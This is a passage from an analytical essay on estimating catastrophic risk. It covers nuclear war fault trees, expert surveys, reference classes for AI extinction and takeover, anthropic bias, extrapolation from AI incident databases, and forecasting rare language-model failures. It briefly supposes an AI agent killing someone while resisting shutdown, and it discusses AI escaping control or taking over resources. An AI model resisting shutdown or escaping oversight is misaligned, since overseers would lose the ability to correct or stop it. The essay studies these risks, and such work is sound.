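| Chance that a leader launches in calm times | 1 in 3 on average | one case, in 1995, without a launch |
| Chance that a leader launches in a crisis | anything from 0% to 100% | no cases |

The time available makes a great difference. The model gives the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline as

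e^(−time available ÷ average time to resolve)

If operators take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve a false alarm and have 16 minutes, the chance that they run out of time is about 1%. If the apparent attack comes from a submarine just off the coast, they have almost no time, and the chance is close to 100%. At the average US rate of 143 first alarms a year, a three-week crisis would include about eight.

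The researchers ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing a value for each uncertain input. The annual probability of inadvertent war had a mean of 2% and a median of 0.9%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. When they assumed that no leader would believe a warning in calm times, the mean fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

A rough version of the calculation for calm times shows where such figures come from. Suppose the two countries together have 1.7 Threat Assessment Conferences a year, or 63 in 37 years, and that effectively none has gone further. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 65 chance that the next one will reach a leader, who then launches with probability 1 in 3:

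1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3 ≈ 0.9% a year

Two of the three factors come from the rule for zero events, which depends on an arbitrary starting belief. As with near misses, the number of alarms barely affects the estimate. Half as many alarms would mean half as much evidence that operators catch them, so the estimate would still be about 0.85%. Barrett and colleagues noticed a milder form of this effect in the full model, where reducing the alarms lowers the risk by less than one would expect.

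They acknowledge these limits. The alarm counts were already three decades old in 2013, because the US military had stopped releasing them. The method probably overstates some of the probabilities, while the model leaves out many ways for the system to fail. The model's mean of 2% is below the 8% upper bound from the 37-year record, but this is a weak test. A constant annual rate of 7%, the top of the model's range, would have given only a 0.3% chance of 81 years without a nuclear war.

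Models of other routes have similar gaps. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, estimated in 2008 how often a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis would end in full-scale war. In the version that Baum and colleagues describe, a dangerous initiating event occurs 0.06 times a year and becomes a crisis in a third of cases. Hellman had no data for the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use, or that nuclear use leads to full-scale war, so he tried values from 10% to 50% for each. These values give a probability of full-scale war between 0.02% and 0.5% a year.

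Baum and colleagues then tried to map every route to nuclear war. Their model has 14, six of which begin with a deliberate first strike during a war or crisis. The other eight begin with a mistaken belief that a nuclear attack has occurred, caused by a false alarm or by an accidental, unauthorized or terrorist explosion. They declined to assign probabilities to these routes because doing so would take considerable guesswork and probably give a badly wrong answer. Anyone who calculates a total from fewer routes has to make the same kind of guesses and leaves out some of the risk.

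### What the models can be used for

Barrett and colleagues also used their model to compare policies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If each took its forces off alert half the time, without the other being able to tell when, the median would fall to 0.5%. An error in the launch probability would raise or lower all these figures together, so the comparison may be sound even if the 0.9% estimate is badly wrong.

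A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended this kind of use in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). Congress had ordered the study in the defence act for 2020. The committee considered nine methods, including game theory, fault-tree-style risk assessment and simulations of individual behaviour. It found that each suits different purposes and that there is a "fundamental lack of direct evidence" about nuclear war. For some parts of the risk, experts' opinions are often the only information available.

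The committee did not estimate the risk and could not tell whether it was rising or falling. It concluded that relative risks may be more useful to a decision-maker than absolute ones, and that risk analysis can help with narrower problems, such as how reliable a country's weapons are. Using relative risks is sensible when choosing among nuclear policies, but dividing money between nuclear war and other dangers still requires absolute figures.

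### Asking nuclear experts

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked experts and superforecasters directly for the absolute risk. The main question was how likely it is that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The survey, run by the Forecasting Research Institute with the Open Nuclear Network, was the largest of its kind. The experts needed at least five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree, while the superforecasters had a proven record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. Both groups wrote out their reasons, and the typical participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires.

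| Group | People | Median | Middle half of answers | Median as an annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.25% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% |

Half of the experts gave estimates outside a range whose upper end is more than 18 times its lower end. Experts with high estimates pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control, while those with low estimates pointed to the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 and leaders' interest in avoiding a catastrophe.

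The disagreement over near misses came up again when the researchers asked how an accidental nuclear explosion before 2030 would change the forecast. About half of the experts said they would raise it. Roughly 15% of participants said they would lower it, because they thought the shock would push governments to reduce the danger.

These figures are hard to reconcile with other estimates. The fault tree's median for a single route to war between two countries was 0.9% a year, more than three times the experts' median for all routes and all countries. The definitions differ, since a mistaken launch might kill fewer than 10 million people, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

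Two groups of superforecasters also gave inconsistent estimates. Williams and colleagues report that 88 superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 1.8% that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, or about 0.06% a year. The 41 in the later survey gave 0.05% a year for a death toll of only 10 million. The difference is small, but the second estimate should be at least as high as the first, because any catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 10 million people.

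More specific questions don't necessarily produce agreement. In 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London within a month, and the highest answer was four million times the lowest. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment held workshops at which 36 experts and forecasters worked through detailed hypothetical crises, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance of moving from each stage of escalation to the next. The organisers still found an "extraordinary level of uncertainty", which they attributed mainly to deep disagreements about how escalation works.

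### From nuclear war to extinction

Nuclear winter is the most widely discussed route from nuclear war to extinction, because blast and radiation would not reach everyone. Soot from burning cities would rise above the rain that normally washes it out and block sunlight, possibly for years. Harvests would fail even in countries far from the fighting. For everyone to die, the cold and hunger would have to last long enough to kill every remaining group, including those with stored food, fishing grounds or a milder climate.

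Each of these steps is uncertain. The National Academies list fires and nuclear winter among the effects that researchers do not yet understand well or find hard to quantify. To predict how societies would respond, analysts rely on evidence from far smaller disasters. Barrett and colleagues mention extinction as a possible result of a US–Russia war, but the articles they cite for it are from 1983.

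The few published estimates vary widely. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 1% for extinction through nuclear war by 2100, according to Aird's database. Ord estimated a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war in a century. In 2015, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave 0.005% for either extinction or a collapse without recovery, which is 1/200 of the conference figure.

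David Denkenberger made one of the more explicit calculations in 2018. He took the annual probability of war from Barrett and colleagues' fault tree and based the damage on a survey sent to 31 researchers, of whom seven replied, including himself. He calculated an expected loss of 0.29% of humanity's long-term potential per year. Another researcher, Anders Sandberg, adapted the model and got 0.051%.

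Dividing such estimates by the probability of war gives the implied chance that a war would end in existential catastrophe. The experts put the probability of a war that kills more than 10 million people at 0.25% a year, or about 22% over a century. If that is right, Ord's figure implies that about 1 in 220 such wars would end in existential catastrophe, Pamlin and Armstrong's implies 1 in 4,400, and the conference figure implies about 1 in 20. None of these ratios has been tested against an actual war.

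Undiscovered asteroids larger than 1 km hit Earth so rarely that the risk of extinction from them is at most about 1 in 60,000 a century, however deadly an impact would be. For nuclear war, the corresponding limit is 22% using the experts' median and about 5% using the superforecasters'. Most of the uncertainty about extinction therefore remains in the final estimate.

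## Counting past cases: the search for a reference class

Most everyday risk estimates come from counting how often something has happened before. AI has never caused human extinction, so anyone using this method has to count something else, such as animal extinctions or inventions that people feared. The resulting estimates run from zero to 67%, depending mainly on what the researcher counts.

### One case, many classes

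The English logician John Venn described the underlying difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes at once, and an outcome can be common in one of them and rare in another. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a rodeo at which only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid. Ten of the spectators were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if we treat him as a spectator, 10% if we treat him as a scout and 33% if we treat him as a Canadian. (In this version the totals happen to settle the matter. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them was both, and that must be Alfred. Real cases are rarely so helpful.)

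The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. That rules out treating Alfred as a mere spectator. But it doesn't help us choose between scouts and Canadians, since neither group contains the other, and narrowing the class further leaves only Alfred.

In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argues that every major interpretation of probability has its own version of the problem, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. Someone who reports a belief about AI still has to decide which frequencies, if any, should guide it.

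Insurers and hospitals can use outcomes to reduce disagreement between their models, but extinction forecasters can't. Suppose two models fit a hospital's records equally well but differ on which patients will return within 12 weeks. The patients on whom they differ form a class, and their outcomes will show that at least one of the models is wrong. Roth and Tolbert prove that repeating this step removes most of the disagreement when there are many predictions to check. They add that it doesn't help with a single prediction, and human extinction can't happen more than once.

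### What a usable sample needs

A past frequency is a good guide to the next case if the same process produced all the cases, the rate has stayed steady, and there are enough of them to count. Asteroid impacts come close to meeting all of these conditions, while AI meets none.

The process is different because the systems people fear would be far more capable than those already in use. A system that can outwit its operators would cause harm in different ways from a chatbot that answers questions badly, though both may be "AI".

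The rate is unlikely to be steady either. In late 2022 people mostly used chatbots to answer questions and draft text, while by 2026 many were using AI agents that write software and operate computers with little supervision. Companies also change their safeguards from one model to the next. Greater capability probably raises the annual hazard and better safeguards lower it, so the hazard could be rising or falling.

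As for numbers, widely used chatbots have existed for about four years. With zero extinctions in four years, Laplace's rule gives

(0 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 1/6

or about 17% for the next year. Continuing the calculation gives a 67% chance of extinction within ten years. *Homo sapiens*, on the other hand, has survived for about 300,000 years, and the same rule then gives about 1 in 300,000 for the next year. The two answers differ by a factor of 50,000, although both come from a perfect record of survival.

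Neither is a sensible estimate of the risk from AI. The four-year record is about AI, but it is so short that nearly all of the 17% comes from the rule's starting assumption. The longer record contains plenty of evidence about volcanoes and disease but little about AI, because computers did not exist for almost all of it.

Counting something other than years doesn't help. Suppose people have as many conversations with chatbots next year as in all previous years combined. Laplace's rule then gives a nearly 50% chance that at least one of those conversations leads to extinction, whether the past total is a thousand or a trillion.

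Even for natural extinction, which has a record spanning hundreds of millions of years, the estimated rate depends on the reference class. Ord's book estimates the rate from the lifetimes of several species and from the frequency of mass extinctions. The results differ by a factor of 500, from 1 in 100 million a year, based on mass extinctions, to 1 in 200,000 a year, based on how long the Neanderthals lasted.

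### Freitas-Groff's classes

The most thorough attempt to find reference classes for AI is Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). It concerns superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. He calls the work rough and offers the results as priors to be revised in light of other arguments.

His main figures cover the first fifty years after such a system is invented, so they don't account for the chance that nobody invents one. His summary still presents them as the risk of extinction by 2070.

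| Reference class for extinction | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species facing a newly capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Other alleged threats to humanity | 0% | 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| AI systems to date | 0% | 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Products with serious defects | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
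| All classes combined | – | – | 3.75% | 0.032% |

He gives the most weight to what happened to other species when a more capable one appeared. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans arrived, as did 67% of megafauna genera (the broader groups that contain species). But humans are only one of eight great ape species, and he knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. Averaging over all eight reduces the 50% to 6.25%, and averaging over about 450 primate species reduces it to 0.11%. The 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% estimates all use the same extinctions, and the choice between them depends on whether AI would be like a human or like a typical clever animal.

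The analogy has some force because people already use it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Many arguments about AI are also about intelligence in general. If nearly any goal gives an intelligent agent a reason to gather resources, clever animals should show some sign of this too. But Freitas-Groff notes that humans wiped out animals by hunting them and spreading disease, which may have little to do with how AI would behave. People also design AI, whereas mammoths could not influence how humans evolved.

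How quickly an AI would cause extinctions is another guess. Humans took tens of thousands of years to eliminate the megafauna, so an AI that moved at the same pace would cause almost no extinctions in fifty years. Freitas-Groff also considers an AI whose pace depends on how much computation it performs, which could cause as many extinctions in fifty years as humans have in their entire history. His estimate gives weight to both possibilities.

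The class he weights next most heavily contains other things that people have argued could end humanity, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. The estimated probabilities of extinction from these are low because killing everyone is hard, which is also true for AI. However, an AI with a goal might look for survivors, unlike an asteroid. This class also contains no human extinctions, so its probabilities are estimates from models and share those models' weaknesses.

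For threatening inventions, he listed past technologies that an observer might reasonably have expected to cause an extinction-like catastrophe. None did, so he applied Jeffreys' version of the rule for zero events. His figures imply about nine broad categories of invention, which give a probability of 0.5/10, or 5%, or about 80 individual inventions, which give 0.6%. AI clearly belongs in this class, but the list depends on which inventions he found threatening, and the result depends heavily on the starting belief. He expects the estimate to be too high.

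He has little confidence in the remaining two classes. For current AI systems, he took a database of incidents and extrapolated the pattern of deaths to eight billion, but the database had at most a few dozen fatal incidents and none of his curves passed a test of fit. The highest figure in that row also seems to be an error, because it equals his ten-year maximum, while his annual figures imply about 0.5% over fifty years.

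Good data exists on recalls of products such as cars, drugs and meat. About 58.5% of car models are recalled within fifty years, but hardly any of the defects involved kill the owner, let alone anyone else. Recalls also become more common as regulators get stricter, so a rising recall rate can be a sign of greater safety.

Freitas-Groff separately estimated what share of humanity's resources AI would control, since people could lose most of their power without dying out.

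| Reference class for control of resources | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 0.000000008% | 50% | 5.99% | 0.0141% |
| Governments and companies | 4.7% | 50% | 20% | 29.4% |
| Inventions that transformed society | 1.25% | 17.8% | 13.67% | 9.17% |
| Forecast AI share of the economy | 34.3% | 69.3% | 30.5% | 55.8% |

He included governments and companies because they combine many minds and can do things no individual can. But they are made of people, who often hand over resources willingly, and it is hard to say which resources belong to the organisation and which to its members. The row for inventions gives the chance that a major invention changes the world, which is not really a share of resources. In the last row, the arithmetic mean is below the lowest estimate, which is impossible, so at least one of those figures is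 wrong. He also considers the forecasts behind that row naive.

He concludes from these classes that the share of resources AI controls would probably be larger than the probability that it causes extinction. The comparison is suggestive, but an AI could run much of the economy while doing exactly what people want, so a high figure in this table need not mean a catastrophe.

### Why the choice of average matters

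The combined estimate for extinction is 3.75% with one kind of average and 0.032% with the other, a difference of more than a hundredfold. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number. For two estimates, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, so it falls halfway between them in orders of magnitude. (Freitas-Groff uses odds instead of probabilities, which makes little difference when the numbers are small.)

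His two favoured classes have arithmetic means of 6.69% and 0.00539%. With equal weights, they combine to

(6.69% + 0.00539%) / 2 = 3.35%

with the arithmetic mean, or

√(0.0669 × 0.0000539) = 0.19%

with the geometric mean. If the lower estimate were ten times lower still, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 3.35%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.06%. One is nearly deaf to small estimates, and the other can be dragged down by a single tiny one.

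Whether to combine the estimates with an arithmetic or a geometric mean depends on what they represent. If the two reference classes are competing hypotheses about what AI is like, and we give each a 50% chance of being right, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean makes more sense if the classes are noisy measurements of the same quantity, with errors as likely to be tenfold too high as tenfold too low. Forecasters often use it for this reason when they pool people's judgements.

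The first description seems to fit better here, because mammoths and asteroids are not two measurements of the same thing. This favours the higher figure, but that figure depends almost entirely on the weight given to the animal analogy, and Freitas-Groff chose that weight by intuition. A single zero also makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaced each zero with the next-lowest estimate. He didn't do this for the arithmetic mean, which is probably why the geometric mean for current AI systems is the higher of the two.

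### Tetlock's defence of broad classes

*Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) lists John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who doubted that unique events can have probabilities. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, replies that events are seldom as unique as they look. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes his example of Greece leaving the eurozone, a possibility in 2015. No country had left before, but a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, at countries that had withdrawn from international agreements, or at forced changes of currency. Tetlock makes the same case for the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

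Some evidence suggests that this habit helps. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, studied written explanations from a series of forecasting tournaments. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile during a particular summer. One forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017. The researchers trained a program to recognise the second type of explanation and found that the best forecasters wrote more of them.

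This was a correlation, and good forecasters may have other habits that explain it. Karvetski and colleagues also say that a shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes predict better than a reference class that lumps together unlike cases. Their questions ran from several weeks to about a year, and many concerned topics with long records, such as elections and prices. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) write that the whole research programme was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve quickly, and that estimating extreme risks was never the goal.

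Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a perfect reference class and that AI extinction differs from other events only in degree, but they think the degree is what matters. Their spectrum starts with coin tosses, followed by car accidents, then political crises such as the Greek one, with AI extinction much further along. Proposed reference classes for AI extinction include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They think none of these helps a forecaster judge the main questions, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

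They are right about the first of those questions, and Freitas-Groff's figures don't address it because they start from the invention of such a system. On the second, they slightly overstate their case. The fate of other species is evidence, though weak, about what happens when a more capable agent appears. If clever animals never harmed their neighbours, people would have less reason to worry about AI.

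Weak evidence could still provide a starting point, as Freitas-Groff intends, but its usefulness depends on how much strong evidence follows. For a fast-moving political question, strong evidence may come every week and soon outweigh a poor starting point. Evidence about AI extinction is much scarcer, so a person who started from his 3.75% and one who started from his 0.032% would probably still disagree widely. *Improving judgments of existential risk* warns that short-run forecasts can help only if they cover real precursors of the catastrophe, and people disagree about which events those are.

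Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, complains that people invoke the "outside view" (a forecast from past cases) to shut down an argument. Others complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side proposes its favourite class. Freitas-Groff replies that listing many classes at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. This seems to be the best use for reference classes. In his tables, an extinction estimate well above 10% requires relying on the record of humans and animals, or treating a car recall as comparable to a global disaster. That gives the two sides something more specific to argue about, though it doesn't settle which figure a government should use.

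### What survivors cannot observe

A further problem with counting past extinctions is that nobody is left to record one. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this makes historical records understate the risk. "Anthropic" refers to the fact that an observation requires an observer.

Imagine 1,000 planets like ours, with a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption on each during a given period. If 10% of the populations that suffer an eruption survive it, there are 500 planets with no eruption and 50 with survivors. When the people on these 550 planets study their rocks, only 1 in 11 finds signs of an eruption. The true chance was 1 in 2, so the record understates it by a factor of 5.5. In the paper's notation, where P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the factor is

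(1 − P + PQ) / Q

As Q approaches zero, this grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give us no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

Ćirković and colleagues apply this to a 1983 argument by Piet Hut and Martin Rees that particle colliders were unlikely to trigger a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays had been producing more violent collisions for billions of years without doing so. They reply that we could only have found ourselves on a planet that had survived. They prefer a later calculation by Max Tegmark and Bostrom, based on when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that such disasters are rare.

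The bias mainly affects hazards estimated from traces on the Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash. Telescope surveys avoid most of it, because an asteroid that has yet to hit us is visible however deadly it would be. AI has no long record to correct. But the argument would undermine the reassuring figure of 1 in 300,000 derived from human survival, and it could partly explain why natural threats look so much safer than man-made ones.

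Some, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas, deny that there is a bias. A story by another philosopher, John Leslie, shows why one might. A prisoner faces a large firing squad, hears the shots and finds himself alive. He could not have observed his own death, yet he has good reason to think the marksmen meant to miss. Similarly, long survival is more likely in a safe world than in a dangerous one, so it is evidence of safety even though nobody could have observed human extinction.

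The planets example leaves this out because it puts the danger at 50% on every planet. If some planets are safer than others, survivors on the dangerous ones will still underestimate their risk, but there will be few of them. Most survivors will be on safe planets, where a clean record is an accurate guide to the risk.

A more general model in the same paper seems to support the critics. It covers N periods, in which observers have survived k disasters, and it treats both the frequency and the deadliness of disasters as unknown. Working through its formula gives an average estimate for the frequency of

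(k + 1) / (N + 2)

This is Laplace's rule with no correction. Ćirković and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and it depends on counting our survival as evidence. Someone who takes survival for granted, and asks only what a survivor would expect to see, will still find a bias. The dispute is about whether our existence can be evidence, so more data on past disasters would not settle it.

It matters much less for smaller disasters. If humanity is certain to survive an event, such as an AI accident that kills ten people, Q and the factor in the original model are both 1, so the record needs no correction.

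## Extrapolating from smaller AI harms

Some AI accidents have already killed people, and researchers could try to extrapolate from them to the largest disasters, as they have from small asteroid impacts to large ones. They would need a record of how often incidents of each size occur and a reason to think the largest would follow the same pattern.

### From frequent harms to rare ones

The calculation starts with a frequency-severity curve, which gives the number of events a year that do at least a certain amount of harm. For many hazards the upper end of this curve, called the tail, is close to a power law:

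N(x) = N₁ × x^(−b)

N(x) is the number of events a year that kill at least x people, N₁ is the number that kill at least one, and b is the slope. Suppose 100 AI incidents a year kill at least one person. If b is 1, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an incident ten times rarer, and the chance that one kills all eight billion people is 1 in 80 million a year. That chance rises to about 1 in 900 if b is 0.5 and falls to about 1 in 7 trillion if b is 1.5.

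Researchers therefore need enough data to estimate the slope reliably. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) estimates a slope of about 2.2 from 4,039 observations of deaths and tests whether the tail has changed over time. Freitas-Groff had too few fatal AI incidents to fit a reliable curve.

Without data on extreme harms, a modeller has to choose the tail of the distribution, which sets how likely those harms are. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) describes how to do this for a warehouse robot. The modeller starts with failure data from ordinary machines and adds a small probability of an extreme failure, whose size follows a heavy-tailed distribution (huge values are rare but not negligible). Experts can set both that probability and the heaviness of the tail. If they raise the usual measure of heaviness from 0.5 to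 1, a failure 10,000 times the typical scale becomes 2,500 times more likely. The result is a subjective estimate, even though a statistical model produces it.

There is much better data on terrorist attacks than on AI harms. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a study of more than 13,000 attacks over about 50 years, whose death tolls follow a power law. Extrapolating that power law to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years.

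titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The pattern holds over three orders of magnitude, and the calculation assumes that it holds for another seven. A slight downward bend in the line would make the answer at least a thousand times smaller. The slope also changed during the period, with an exponent that varied between 1.5 and 3. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

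The method is more convincing when the predicted harm is closer in size to the observed ones. Clauset and Woodard (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, find it puzzling that attacks with such different causes form such a regular pattern. They take this regularity as a sign that small attacks can help predict large ones. But their main example of a large attack is 9/11, which killed about 3,000 people. An attack that killed everyone would be more than two million times as deadly and would probably need a different kind of weapon.

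The same objection applies more strongly to AI. titotal expects that if anyone could fit a curve to deaths from AI, it would give a very low probability of extinction. The curve would describe the chatbots, cars and other systems that caused those deaths, not the future systems that people fear, so any estimate from it, low or high, would be weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

### What the incident databases record

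Even a curve for today's systems would be hard to fit. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, had reached incident number 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The database's editors added 148 incidents from May to July, up from 108 in Atherton's roundup for November to January. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December.

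The totals differ so much partly because the two projects count different things. The OECD's software sorts news stories and includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. On 2 December it listed Elon Musk's warning about human extinction as a hazard and gave the type of harm as physical death. A day earlier, it had listed fake photographs that showed two South Korean actors on a date as an incident. A third collection, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), includes only incidents that have become public, so it leaves out any harm that a company keeps quiet.

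Researchers' choices also affect the count. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched for earlier ones. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Some of the new entries describe events from as early as 2020, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals for past years keep changing.

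*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the database tracks reality in one of the few areas where a check was possible. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision. From January 2019 to February 2025, the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month, while the database recorded at most four incidents a month. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), and allowing for reporting delays did not strengthen the correlation much.

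The worst problem for a frequency-severity curve is that journalists are more likely to report large accidents than small ones. Suppose 1,000 AI accidents in a year kill one person each, 100 kill ten and 10 kill a hundred. If the press covers 1% of the one-death accidents, 10% of the ten-death accidents and all of the hundred-death accidents, the database will contain ten of each. Anyone who fitted a curve to these entries would conclude that an accident is as likely to kill a hundred people as one.

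It is also unclear which deaths to count. One new entry concerns a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school that reportedly involved an AI targeting system. Another concerns Google's earthquake alert system, which reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people before the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria. The earthquake killed tens of thousands of people, and a researcher could attribute none or a great many of those deaths to the failure. That choice would determine the largest value in the data, and the slope depends heavily on that value, as it did in the infrasound record of asteroid impacts.

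Some databases record severity as a rating instead of a death toll. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses 1,498 incidents from a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), each with 30 ratings covering different kinds of harm and how it occurred. These ratings help show who suffers from AI and how, but fitting a power law requires a quantity such as deaths or dollars.

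Finally, the systems and their use are changing quickly. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, though the authors consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. But the worst cases became more serious. In 2022, a typical story was an airline's chatbot inventing a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths.

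Researchers could correct for growing use by dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use. But if incidents become less frequent and more severe at the same time, that correction is not enough, because the slope itself is changing. The kinds of incident are also changing. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. Trout and colleagues say insurers' models need losses to follow a stable or slowly changing pattern. They doubt that insurers can price coverage for AI agents from past losses alone, even for the length of an ordinary policy.

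### A disaster that kills fifty people

Forecasters expect larger accidents. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely an AI-driven event is to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will occur by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

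Such forecasts depend heavily on the threshold for harm. In January 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* gave an 80% chance to a malfunction that kills 100 people or does $1 billion in damage. The Institute's experts implied only about a 16% chance by 2031 for the event they forecast, but that event requires $100 billion in damage if fewer than 50 people die. An outage could meet either threshold without killing anyone.

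The experts don't seem to place the largest disasters on the same curve as ordinary accidents. They put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% to 5%, depending on how fast the technology advances. That would kill 16 million times as many people as a 50-death accident, yet they consider it only 12 to 62 times less likely. A power law through these points would have a slope of about 0.2 or 0.3, compared with 2.2 for deaths in climate extremes. Presumably they think a global catastrophe would happen in a different way, in which case the number of ordinary accidents is little help in estimating its probability.

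An event that most people already expect also can't change their minds much. Suppose someone gives AI extinction a 5% chance, and thinks an AI accident that kills 50 people by 2035 is 90% likely if extinction is coming and 60% likely if it isn't. If the accident happens, Bayes' theorem raises their estimate to about 7%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 1%. On these assumptions, reaching 2035 without such an accident would be stronger evidence than having one.

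The cause of a deadly AI incident would matter more than the death toll for estimating extinction risk. If a faulty AI controller shut down a hospital's power, the deaths would show that people had trusted an unreliable system, but not that AI systems try to escape control. An agent that killed one person while resisting shutdown would be better evidence that they do. Even then, the incident might lower the risk by frightening governments into action, as some of the Institute's forecasters expect warning events to do.

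Small harms would be better evidence about the risk of catastrophe if a catastrophe were made up of them. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a future in which disinformation, concentrated wealth and power, and other harms worsen one another until together they cause or amount to a catastrophe. Someone who takes this view has good reason to monitor today's incidents. But a frequency-severity curve treats each incident as a separate event, so it would miss the interactions that make this future dangerous.

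### Forecasting a model's rarest failures

Extrapolation works better on a narrower question that researchers can test. Before releasing a language model, a company may test it on a few thousand queries, but the public will send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask whether the company can predict failures too rare to appear in its tests.

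Their method relies on near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have had a small chance of complying, because its answers are partly random. The researchers measure this chance for each query, either by repeating the query or from the probabilities the model assigns to words. They then look at how the highest chance grows as they add queries.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. Increasing the number of queries tenfold shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same proportion, so the riskiest of 10,000 queries should have a chance of about 10^(−2.67), or 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues convert the chances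 to a scale on which this pattern is a straight line, fit the line to the ten riskiest test queries and extend it.

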